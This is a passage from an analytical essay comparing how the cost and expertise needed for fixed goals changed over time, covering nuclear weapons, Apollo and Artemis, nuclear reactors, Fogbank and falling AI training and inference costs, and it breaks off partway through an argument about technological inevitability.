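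A forecaster who avoided that mistake could easily have made the other one, which was to assume that a bomb would become quicker to build and that many countries would therefore soon have one. This error lasted much longer. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would be able to produce nuclear bombs without difficulty. In the 1990s, most official American and Israeli estimates expected Iran to have nuclear weapons by 2000. The expected date later moved to 2005, then 2010, then 2015.

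To correct these forecasts, the forecasters needed to know which governments would try, how urgently they would work and whether they could manage their own scientists, as well as having better technical information. In 1946, only one of the ten countries that would eventually build a bomb had finished a programme, and seven of the others had not yet decided to start.

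## Goals that became no cheaper, or dearer

An atomic bomb probably became cheaper to build even though later programmes took longer. Some other goals show no clear fall in cost. In a Mastodon post, the mathematician Terence Tao says that decades of work on jets made transatlantic flight affordable for middle-class travellers, but he thinks the cost of Moon landings has not fallen significantly since 1969. Recent nuclear reactors in the United States and France have cost far more than those of the early 1970s.

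A higher cost may only mean that the goal has changed or that the project was wasteful. The requirements for a goal rise only if a competent team would now need more money, time or expertise to get the same result, for example because suppliers have closed or experienced people have retired.

### What Apollo cost

The American Apollo programme landed people on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972. Its cost in modern money depends on what people count and how they adjust for inflation. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* and Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, include buildings, salaries and overheads, while Stine uses a narrower total:

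| Estimate | Cost at the time | Adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stine | $19.4 billion | $98 billion in 2008 dollars |
| Dreier | $25.8 billion | $264 billion in 2019 dollars |
| The Planetary Society | $25.8 billion | $309 billion in 2025 dollars |
| Dreier, as a share of the economy | $25.8 billion | $641 billion in 2019 dollars |

Most of the disagreement comes from the price index. Stine adjusts for prices in the whole economy, and the same method would turn $25.8 billion into about $130 billion in 2008 dollars, or very roughly $190 billion today. The $309 billion figure uses an index that NASA, the US space agency, keeps for aerospace projects, whose costs have risen faster than other prices. It is useful for estimating what Apollo's work would cost at today's aerospace prices. But it removes any general rise in those prices, so the economy-wide index is better for judging whether Moon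 landings have become more expensive relative to everything else. The $641 billion figure instead reflects the share of national income spent on Apollo.

### What Artemis has cost so far

Artemis is NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. Its astronauts launch in the Orion capsule on a large rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and will transfer to a separate lander near the Moon. *NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2021) projected total spending of $93 billion from fiscal year 2012 through 2025.

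No Artemis crew has landed on the Moon yet. The crew of Artemis II flew around it in April 2026 (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III*, 2026). Artemis III was originally meant to be the landing, but its crew will now practise docking with test versions of the landers in Earth orbit in 2027. In its October update, NASA (2026) still planned to land on Artemis IV in 2028, but Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026) reports that outside experts doubt that date. China aims to land astronauts by 2030.

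Artemis now receives $7.8 billion a year, and in November 2026 the White House asked Congress for $2 billion more, according to the Russian news report *NASA может получить дополнительные $2 млрд на программу Artemis* (2026). Three more years at the present rate would bring the total to about $116 billion by the end of fiscal 2028, or perhaps $130 billion in 2025 dollars. That is 40% to 70% of Apollo's cost, depending on the price index.

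The first Artemis landing may well cost less than the whole Apollo programme, which made six landings, but this is a small saving after half a century. Apollo's total also included the cost of haste, since its first landing came eight years after Congress funded it in 1961, while Artemis will have taken at least 16 years. Artemis also started with engines, boosters and launch facilities that NASA already had.

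The cost of each additional flight is more discouraging. The NASA Office of Inspector General estimated that one launch of SLS and Orion would cost $4.1 billion: $2.2 billion for the rocket, $1.3 billion for the capsule and the service module that powers it, and $568 million for ground systems. The estimate excludes all development costs and the lander. NASA discards all the hardware after one flight except the capsule and the ground systems.

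### How much the mission has changed

Artemis is a more ambitious mission than Apollo. SpaceX's lander is 171 feet tall and Blue Origin's is 53 feet, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*, while Apollo's was about half the height of Blue Origin's. SpaceX's lander needs 10 to 20 tanker flights to refuel it in Earth orbit, and nobody has attempted refueling on that scale. Artemis is also going to the Moon's south pole rather than near the equator, where Apollo landed. Slopes at the pole can reach 20 degrees, but NASA requires the landers to tolerate slopes of only 8 degrees.

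NASA also accepts less risk. Its limit for the first Artemis landings is about a 1 in 30 chance of losing the crew over the whole mission, compared with about 1 in 10 for Apollo. Each lander must also land on the Moon without a crew before it carries one there. These requirements add to the cost, but none of the audits includes an estimate of how much, so we can't calculate what an Apollo-style landing would cost now.

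The Planetary Society puts the cost of Apollo's lunar module at $2.4 billion, or about $28 billion in 2025 dollars. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* projects that NASA will spend just over $18 billion through 2030 on its lander programme, which covers two designs, both much larger than Apollo's. This rough comparison is good evidence that landers have become cheaper for NASA, but weaker evidence about their full cost, because the companies are also spending their own money and neither has finished its lander.

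### How much is procurement

Some of Artemis's cost comes from how the government chose to buy it. In 2010 Congress told NASA to adapt hardware and contracts from the Space Shuttle and a cancelled Moon programme. NASA therefore gave the main contracts to existing suppliers without competition, and mostly agreed to pay whatever the work cost plus a fee. By the time NASA could have looked for another company to build the rocket's stages, switching would have cost $4.5 billion, according to an estimate by its Office of Inspector General.

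Changes in NASA's plans added to its costs. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) examines four systems that NASA cancelled or may reuse elsewhere. The combined value of their contracts had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion. One was a second launch tower, which NASA ordered before engineers had settled the design of the rocket stage that made it necessary. The tower's contract grew from $383 million to almost $1.6 billion, partly because the builder had underestimated the work. Changes that NASA ordered to another system, an adapter that joins parts of the rocket, added $203 million to a contract first worth $131 million.

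The landers' fixed-price contracts have grown by only 6% for SpaceX and less than 1% for Blue Origin. But a fixed price doesn't prevent delays, and SpaceX missed its original target of 2024. NASA doesn't always keep to a fixed price either. It moved a module for its planned lunar space station to one in 2021, then went back to paying the contractor's costs in 2024 because a fixed-price contract was too difficult to manage for a development project.

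Jared Isaacman, who leads NASA, thinks that flying a standard rocket more often will help SLS lose its reputation for costing $4 billion a launch. According to *NASA отказалось от второй стартовой платформы SLS и меняет ракету* (2026), another Russian report, he wants to shorten the gap between launches to as little as six to eight months. If half of the $4.1 billion launch cost were a yearly expense that NASA pays however often it flies, launching every eight months instead of every year would cut the cost per launch to about $3.4 billion. That saving would be useful, but far smaller than the fall in the cost of genome sequencing.

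He is also considering replacing an upper stage that only SLS would have used with one based on the Centaur V, which its manufacturer already builds for another rocket. That could save more over time because other customers would help pay for the production line.

### Landing a machine instead

Landing on the Moon without people has become much cheaper. The United States spent $907 million on its early robotic lunar missions, or about $12 billion in 2025 dollars. Surveyor, the soft-lander program among them, officially cost $469 million for seven spacecraft, five of which landed successfully. Adjusted with the same aerospace index, each attempt cost nearly $900 million in 2025 dollars.

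India landed Chandrayaan-3 on the Moon in August 2023 for about $75 million. NASA has bought lunar deliveries from private companies since 2018, and paid Firefly Aerospace about $100 million for one that landed upright in March 2025. Both prices are roughly a tenth of Surveyor's.

The newer landers fail more often, though. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs* counts 11 delivery orders and four launches under NASA's scheme. Of the four landers launched, one never reached the Moon, two landed but tipped over, and Firefly's stayed upright. India's previous lander and one from a private Israeli group crashed in 2019, and a Japanese company's landers crashed in 2023 and 2025. But all four of China's landers between 2013 and 2024 succeeded.

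If only upright landings count and each attempt costs $100 million, NASA has paid about $400 million per success under its scheme. Surveyor's cost per success was about $1.2 billion, so the saving shrinks from ninefold to threefold. Four launches are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and even the landers that tipped over sent back some data. The scheme's costs have also risen by $208.2 million, and its deliveries have been at least 14 months late on average.

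Robotic landers use small computers, cameras and sensors that other industries developed, and rockets that satellite companies also use. A crewed lander can use the same electronics, but its life support, spacesuits and docking systems have few other customers. Owners of robotic landers can also accept a failure that would be intolerable with people on board.

### Nuclear reactors

Crewed Moon landings stopped after 1972, so nobody had much chance to get better at them. Nuclear power is harder to reconcile with the rule that costs fall with practice, because some countries built dozens of reactors in a row.

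French nuclear reactors became more expensive to build as the country gained experience, a pattern Grubler (2010) called "negative learning by doing" in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*. Adjusted for inflation, reactors installed after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per unit of capacity as those of 1974. Costs rose even though France had nearly ideal conditions for learning, with one state-owned utility building standard designs quickly under stable regulations.

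Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* disputes that rising costs are intrinsic to nuclear power, arguing that there is hardly any other field in which people get worse at a task the more they do it. The objection is reasonable, but costs can rise without anyone getting worse. Experienced reactor companies designed larger and more complicated plants, which needed closer supervision by regulators and took longer to build, and the delays could cancel the savings expected from size. In France, costs rose from one reactor model to the next, but there is some evidence that they fell while builders repeated the same model, so much of the rise may have come from changing the design.

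The cost of building nuclear plants rose faster in the United States. Utilities ordered many different designs, and regulators changed the rules while plants were under construction, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Some studies find that American builders learned from experience only when the utility managed construction itself, which suggests that contractors otherwise took the experience with them when they left.

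South Korea is the main example of falling reactor construction costs. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected figures for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that South Korea's costs had roughly halved since its first reactors in the 1970s, and that costs in several other countries had risen much less than in the United States. They concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

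Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the study chose its data selectively and gave too much weight to early demonstration reactors, whose high costs made later plants look better. They also objected to its use of the *overnight cost*, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest to pay. A reactor with an overnight cost of $5 billion, funded by borrowing at 7% and spending evenly, would cost about $6 billion with interest if construction took five years and about $7.2 billion if it took ten. Comparing overnight costs would miss that difference. The South Korean figures also came from the industry, without an independent audit.

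These are serious objections to the exact trend, but the contrast between countries remains. South Korea built similar reactors one after another and finished them fairly quickly, so including interest would probably make its costs look better next to those of the United States. So the claim that reactors always become more expensive with experience seems too strong, although nobody has shown a fall in reactor costs comparable to those in electronics.

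### Rules, redesign and labour

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the costs of American plants to show which had grown. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017. Safety regulation, which people often blame for the American increase, explained only part of that rise. In recent plants, labour productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

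This doesn't show exactly what share of the cost comes from regulation, because when a new rule makes a crew wait for an inspection or rebuild a wall, some of the expense is counted as supervision or low productivity. A rule introduced partway through construction can also cost far more than the same rule would have at the design stage.

Recent plants have also suffered from a loss of suppliers and experience. Two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, cost about $35 billion against an original estimate of about $14 billion, and entered service in 2023 and 2024, around seven years late. France's Flamanville 3 was supposed to cost €3.3 billion and open in 2012. It joined the grid in December 2024, after its cost had risen to about €13 billion. Both projects used new designs, and both followed a long gap in which the country had started hardly any reactors, so builders had to train workers and qualify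 suppliers during construction. Because both projects faced both problems at once, it is hard to tell how much each problem added to the cost.

Part of the rise in cost since the 1970s therefore comes from a change of goal, since reactors now have to meet stricter safety standards. But the need to recruit a new workforce and rebuild a supply chain made even the same reactor more expensive to build. A French team in 2007 would have had to pay for both to build a reactor from 1985.

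### Knowledge that leaves with people

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge. Designers they interviewed at the American weapons laboratories said that equations and computer programs left many questions to judgement, which designers learned over years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing how tests turned out.

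MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the early Soviet and British programmes supported this, because neither was faster than the American one despite having a lot of information about it. They argued that if skill passes mainly from person to person, it could die out once people stop designing and testing weapons. Nuclear weapons could then be partly "uninvented", and a later government would have to work out much of the craft again.

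In the Nth Country Experiment, three beginners designed a plausible bomb on paper. This suggests that a country that had lost its bomb designers would find a second attempt easier than the first attempt was in the 1940s, because it would still know that a bomb is possible and have the published physics. The second attempt may still be harder than continuing without a break would have been.

The United States has had this problem with a material code-named Fogbank, which is used in some of its warheads. When the government began refurbishing one type of warhead around 2000, it needed more Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. A 2009 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process. Almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

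The agency built a new plant and followed the records it had, but the product had problems. It spent another $69 million before production succeeded in 2008, and the warheads were at least a year late. The Los Alamos laboratory later explained that the original material's quality had depended on a feature of the old process that newer equipment had removed. The workers hadn't known the feature was important, so they couldn't have written it down.

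Fogbank is a good example of a fixed goal that became harder and more expensive to reach, since the agency wanted the same material it had made before. But the added cost was small compared with that of the weapons programme, and recovering the lost skill took years rather than decades.

Rocket engines have a similar problem on a larger scale. SLS uses the RS-25, an engine from the Space Shuttle. Scott, of NASA's inspector general's office, told Congress that NASA expected to save 30% on manufacturing each engine, starting with the seventh of 24 new ones. That estimate excluded about $2.3 billion in overheads and other costs of restarting production, or almost $100 million per engine. Some of that money would have been needed even without a gap in production, but a continuous production line would have avoided the cost of restarting.

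### When requirements fall

The cases suggest that five conditions help reduce the cost, time or expertise a goal requires: repetition, steady demand, stable standards, staff retention, and inputs shared with growing industries. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each case met them.

| Case | Repetition | Steady demand | Stable standards | Retained people | Shared inputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
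| Genome sequencing | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Many | Fell enormously |
| Robotic Moon landings | Little | Recent | Yes | Some | Many | Fell about tenfold per attempt |
| South Korean reactors | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Few | Probably fell somewhat |
| French reactors, 1970s to 1990s | Within each model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few | Rose |
| American reactors | Little | No | No | Partly | Few | Rose steeply |
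| Crewed Moon landings | Stopped in 1972 | No | No | Partly | Some | Fell a little, if at all |
| Fogbank | Stopped | No | Yes | No | Few | Rose |

Shared inputs seem to matter most for very large falls in cost. Sequencing and robotic landers both had such inputs, and landers became cheaper with little repetition. But repetition still seems to help teams learn how to land. A team can buy a good camera and computer, but landers from companies that have tried only once or twice often tip over.

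Repeated construction lowers costs only if builders repeat the same design. France built many reactors but kept moving to new models, while South Korea changed its designs less. This difference is the most plausible explanation for why the two countries had different cost results under similar conditions, though it rests partly on South Korean figures that outsiders can't check.

Steady demand helps mostly by keeping the other conditions in place. Manufacturers keep their factories open and suppliers stay in business if they expect another order, and workers have a reason to stay. A lack of orders can be a result of rising costs as well as a cause. American utilities, for example, stopped ordering reactors partly because reactors had become so expensive.

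Stable standards prevent expensive changes, but they don't guarantee that costs will fall. French nuclear regulation was stable, and reactor costs still rose. Fogbank's specification also stayed the same, but that helped very little once the people who knew how to make the material had left.

Keeping skilled staff is valuable, but it costs money. The NASA Office of Inspector General lists keeping the workforce longer than planned among the reasons the cancelled upper stage for SLS went over budget. A retained team saves money only if it has useful work to do. NASA says its own engineers recently redesigned, built and tested a fuel-line part in five months, at about a tenth of an outside supplier's earlier estimate. This is a single example, and the agency is still short of skilled staff. In an assessment that NASA Watch (2026) published in July 2026, GAO warned that a proposed budget cut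 of more than 20% made it uncertain whether NASA could hire the people it needs.

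## The falling cost of a fixed AI capability

AI developers have most of the conditions that crewed spaceflight has lacked since Apollo. They train new models constantly, demand for those models keeps growing, and they share chips and software with a large industry. The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly, but estimates of the annual decline range from a few per cent to 60-fold. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different costs.

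A developer pays the cost of *training* a model once, when it adjusts the model on large amounts of data until it performs well. The cost of *running* the model recurs with every use, and companies usually charge for it by the *token*, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. The cost of *completing a task* also depends on how many tokens the model uses, how often it fails and how much checking its work needs:

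cost per completed task = (tokens per attempt × price per token + cost of checking) ÷ chance of success

This formula assumes that checking catches every failure and that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last.

Developers can partly replace spending on training a model with spending on running it, because many models do better if they produce more tokens before answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with Toby Ord that, when a model can already solve a task this way, spending more on running it is often more efficient than spending more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The definition of a fixed goal therefore has to specify which costs count.

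### Training GPT-2 again

OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 makes a good fixed goal because people have kept training models to match it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy uses CORE, a test that combines 22 evaluations. The original GPT-2 scores 0.256525 on it. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures for the original model and for a January 2026 run that beat its score. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* describes an earlier attempt by Karpathy, five years after the original.

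| Training run | Hardware | Time | Rent per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 Google TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $256 | About $43,000 |
| Karpathy, 2024 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 24 hours | $28 | $672 |
| Karpathy, January 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 3.04 hours | About $24 | About $73 |

The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Both of Karpathy's runs used the same kind of machine at a similar rental price, so nearly all of the drop from $672 to $73 came from better methods. The comparison is slightly inexact because the two projects may have used different tests of success.

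These figures cover only the cost of renting hardware for one successful run, not the salaries, failed experiments and data collection that OpenAI had to pay for in 2019. The $73 also leaves out the work that made the run so cheap, much of which came from modded-nanogpt, a public software project. Anyone who copies the finished method gets that work free.

### Three estimates of better training methods

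*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how much computing a developer needs to train a model to a given level of capability. Better methods and cheaper chips each lower the cost of training, and their effects multiply. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third and the price of computing halves, training costs a sixth as much.

In a 2024 paper, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. Their estimate mainly covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It largely leaves out later stages, such as training a model to reason through a problem, which have since become much more important.

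Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, produced a newer estimate of about sixfold a year. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, soon become too easy to separate the best models, so the paper first puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when C equals D, and if α is 1, it scores 73% when C is one unit higher than D. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores.

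The next step separates better methods from greater computing:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the computing used in training, k is how much extra computing raises capability, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing larger and smaller models that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. On average k was 0.168, so ten times as much computing adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.30 units a year. A developer using the old methods would need about six times as much computing to match one year's improvement in methods, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 5.9.

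The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only three families of four models each. Two of the families give estimates of fourfold and fivefold a year, while the third, LLaMA 3.1, gives twentyfold. If extra computing helps less than assumed, better methods must account for more of the progress. Halving k while keeping the rise in b the same would increase the estimate from sixfold to about 34-fold a year. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimate ranges from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

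The third estimate is much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computing than any before them. On the median line, the computing needed falls 16-fold a year. The average rate is about 60-fold a year when the levels the author trusts most are given more weight. After considering other evidence, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between twofold and 200-fold.

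The table shows what each rate would mean for a training run that costs $100 million today, if computing were its only cost and the price of computing stayed the same:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, mainly pre-training | 3-fold | $11 million |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | $2.8 million |
| MIRI, median of capability levels | 16-fold | $390,000 |
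| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | $28,000 |

The last two rows are hard to take literally because they apply rates from a short and unusual period to every kind of training. But even the first row shows a large saving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says almost all the evidence points to a severalfold fall each year, though relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

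GPT-2's cost fell 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than most of these estimates imply, even though that fall also reflects cheaper chips. One possible reason is that GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Ho and colleagues assume that new methods save the same proportion of computing at every scale, but they warn that the savings may be greater for large models.

### Why followers need less

The MIRI estimate is for the catch-up cost. A follower in AI benefits from the leader's success and publications, as did the countries that built an atomic bomb after the United States. It can also aim for an efficient model, while the leader usually tries to build the most capable one. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods for their computing, instead of the most capable models, their estimate rose from sixfold to about ninefold a year.

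A follower can also learn from the leader's model itself through *distillation*, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a leader spends $100 million on training and a follower matches the result for $5 million through distillation, the follower saves 95%, but only because the leader's model exists. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from this part of their analysis because it would be a mistake to count the whole saving as an improvement in methods.

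Some of the apparent gain may not be real, because later developers are more likely to have tuned their models to well-known benchmarks and more of the questions have leaked into training data. A reader of the MIRI analysis made such objections and thought it overestimated catch-up progress. Another criticism was that the data for certain models were unreliable. The author replied that the compute needed to reach capability levels that did not include those models still fell about 16- to 26-fold a year. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

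Followers' savings also depend on leaders continuing to spend. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes how a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the most important ones needed large amounts of computing to develop and test.

### The price of running a model

For models as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, the price of a million tokens fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* takes these figures from Stanford University's AI Index. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices at several levels of performance fell tenfold or more between April 2023 and March 2025.

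If the price per token falls tenfold but a newer model uses five times as many tokens to reason through a question, the cost of the answer only halves. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, this cost fell five- to tenfold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on AIME, a mathematics contest. This period excludes the earliest years of commercial language models, when prices may have fallen at a different rate.

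Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report a faster fall. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and seven- to tenfold for game-based puzzles.

Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, which they describe as covering PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so for about 0.04 cents, or 725 times less. The cost fell much faster than the usual 13-fold a year, which would have cut it only about 47-fold, to roughly 0.6 cents.

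The timing may help explain the difference. In Roodman and Bye's data, the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium for something no rival offers, until competition removes that premium. If so, part of the early fall is in profit rather than in the cost of running models. A commenter on their article says that AI companies lose money and may instead be selling below cost. Either way, the price is an imperfect guide to what an independent project would have to spend.

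The claim in the article's title also depends on the period. Roodman and Bye say that AI has become cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, apparently comparing how quickly the logarithms of the prices fell. But in sequencing's best four years, from 2007 to 2011, the cost of a genome fell by a factor of about 5.5 a year. By the same logarithmic measure, AI has become cheaper only about 1.5 times as fast as sequencing did in those years. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the comparison's computing data end in 2001 and its electricity data in 1973, so some of the other technologies' histories are incomplete.

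### Why the price estimates disagree

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a far slower fall by measuring prices across the whole market. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens in January. In July it still costs $10, but a new model of the same quality costs $1, and a much better one costs $10. Tracking the January model shows no change in price, while tracking the cheapest model of that quality shows a tenfold fall. A third method uses all the models on sale to estimate how price depends on quality, and then to calculate how the price of a given quality has changed.

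Zhu applies the first and third methods to 21,024 listed prices, linked to a capability scale based on benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of existing models fell about 7% a year, while the quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average listed price rose slightly, so the entire quality-adjusted decline came from better models arriving at similar prices.

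| Measure | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, the same models over time | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |
| Zhu, price per token at equal quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80% to 90% |
| Roodman and Bye, lowest cost of a fixed score | Since 2023 | 92% |

The methods suit different users. A project that needs one fixed result and can switch models freely should look for the cheapest model that works, so the last two rows are closer to what it needs. A government measuring inflation needs to consider the whole market, including customers who keep using an older model.

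The choice between the cheapest model and the whole market does not fully explain the gap, though. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a chosen capability level, and found falls of 37% to 57% a year, still well short of 92%. The capability levels and periods differed, and price per token doesn't reflect savings from models that need fewer tokens to answer the same question.

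The 40% figure is also uncertain. Two months account for half the cumulative fall, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu found signs that six benchmarks used to build the capability scale may have leaked into training data. Removing them barely changed the ranking of the models but slowed the estimated fall to 29% a year, with an interval that includes zero. The index depends on how far apart models are in capability, so two scales that rank models almost identically can still give different rates.

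### From an answer to a finished task

The price of a completed task would be the best measure for most users, but there is little good data on how it has changed. Zhu tried to estimate it by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. One version of the resulting index rose and another fell, and every interval included both a rise and a fall. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu also had to apply to earlier months. He has withdrawn a result on completed tasks from an earlier version of the paper because the data could not establish it. The data also can't be used to test Roodman and Bye's estimate, since they cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier behind it.

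Total spending per task can also rise because models are doing harder tasks. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this point about the longest tasks that leading models can complete half the time. The cost of running a model on such a task has risen sharply, but so has the time a person would need, and the model's cost has stayed at roughly 3% of the person's. If a person costs $100 an hour, the model costs about $3 for a one-hour task and $30 for a ten-hour one. Moving from the first task to the second raises spending per task tenfold, even though the one-hour task has not become more expensive.

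Running the model may also be a small part of the cost of a finished task. Suppose each attempt costs $3, a person spends $20 worth of time checking it, and half the attempts succeed. Each completed task then costs $46 by the formula above. Making the model ten times cheaper to run would cut that only to about $41, while raising the success rate from 50% to 90% at the same model price would cut it to about $26. The cost of reliable finished work may therefore fall much more slowly than the benchmark figures until models' work needs less checking.

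### The frontier becomes more expensive

Reaching a fixed level of performance has become cheaper, but the leading companies have spent more to go beyond it. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI research showing that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, if today's best model cost $100 million to train, next year's best would cost about $350 million. Matching today's model next year would cost about $17 million if better methods cut the computing needed to one-sixth and the price of computing did not change. A report on AI spending could call either figure "the cost of AI".

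Running the best models can be expensive too. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task in tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis. That was up from $3.14 for the previous version, even though Anthropic had since cut one of its charges by 75%. Mid-range models offered about 90% of the capability for a sixth of the cost. Customers have responded to lower prices by using much more AI. Their token use grew more than 25-fold in a year, so their total bills can rise even as each use gets cheaper.

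The first people to see a new AI capability often pay a lot for it. The recorded talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that reasoning models do better on many tasks when people spend more on running them. Spending heavily on a current model can therefore show roughly what a cheaper one may do later. This makes testing for new capabilities expensive when the results would give the most warning.

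Most users don't have to train a model, because the developers of *open-weight* models publish the trained model for anyone with suitable hardware to run. Edwards and Emberson (2026), writing for Epoch AI, report that open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by four months. Someone who can wait about that long pays nothing to train a model of the same general level, because another organisation has already paid for the training. Running the largest open models still takes expensive hardware, but Epoch AI's review of 2025 found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card reached frontier performance within a year.

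These delays describe overall performance, so an open model that has caught up on average may still be worse at a particular task. They also depend on companies continuing to give their models away. If those companies stopped, existing models would remain available, but a newcomer that wanted a better one would have to pay a developer for access or cover the cost of catching up.

### Expertise and the novice trial

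The expertise needed for a given AI capability has fallen along with its cost. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took a specialist laboratory, but today someone can train a similar model by running published code on a rented machine. Using an existing model takes even less skill, since people can instruct it in ordinary language.

It is harder to tell whether AI reduces the expertise needed for other kinds of work. Models do very well on written tests of biological knowledge and can outperform experts at planning and troubleshooting experiments. But written tests do not measure the tacit knowledge used in laboratory work, and a novice may not know what to ask or how to apply the answers over a long task.

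*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this question in a physical laboratory. The paper calls it the largest public trial of its kind. Novices with access to language models were not significantly more likely to complete the full set of tasks than those who had only the internet. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or better motivated. The researchers also registered the study in advance, fixed their statistical plan before they learned which participants had used AI, and had independent judges assess the results.

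The result is good evidence that models' high scores on biology tests in mid-2025 did not translate directly into laboratory skill for the novices using them. It doesn't prove that the models were useless, because a trial can miss a modest benefit, especially when few people in either group finish the work. It also doesn't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. Later models may give clearer instructions and notice more mistakes, but a novice still has to learn to do the work by hand. Only a new trial could measure how far better guidance makes up for that lack of practical skill.

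## Whether falling cost makes a technology inevitable

When the cost of reaching a goal keeps falling, as it has in AI, people may conclude that somebody will eventually reach it whatever anyone else decides. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues for this in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), a Windows on Theory blog post about Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project. He suggests as a general principle that the cost of a new advance falls exponentially, so over time the advance goes from impossible to inevitable.

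The post is short and leaves some steps unstated. In full, the argument needs these:

1. The cost of achieving a new result falls exponentially with time.
2. Some people or organisations always have money to spend, so the cost eventually comes within their reach.
3. At least one of them wants the result enough to pay for it.
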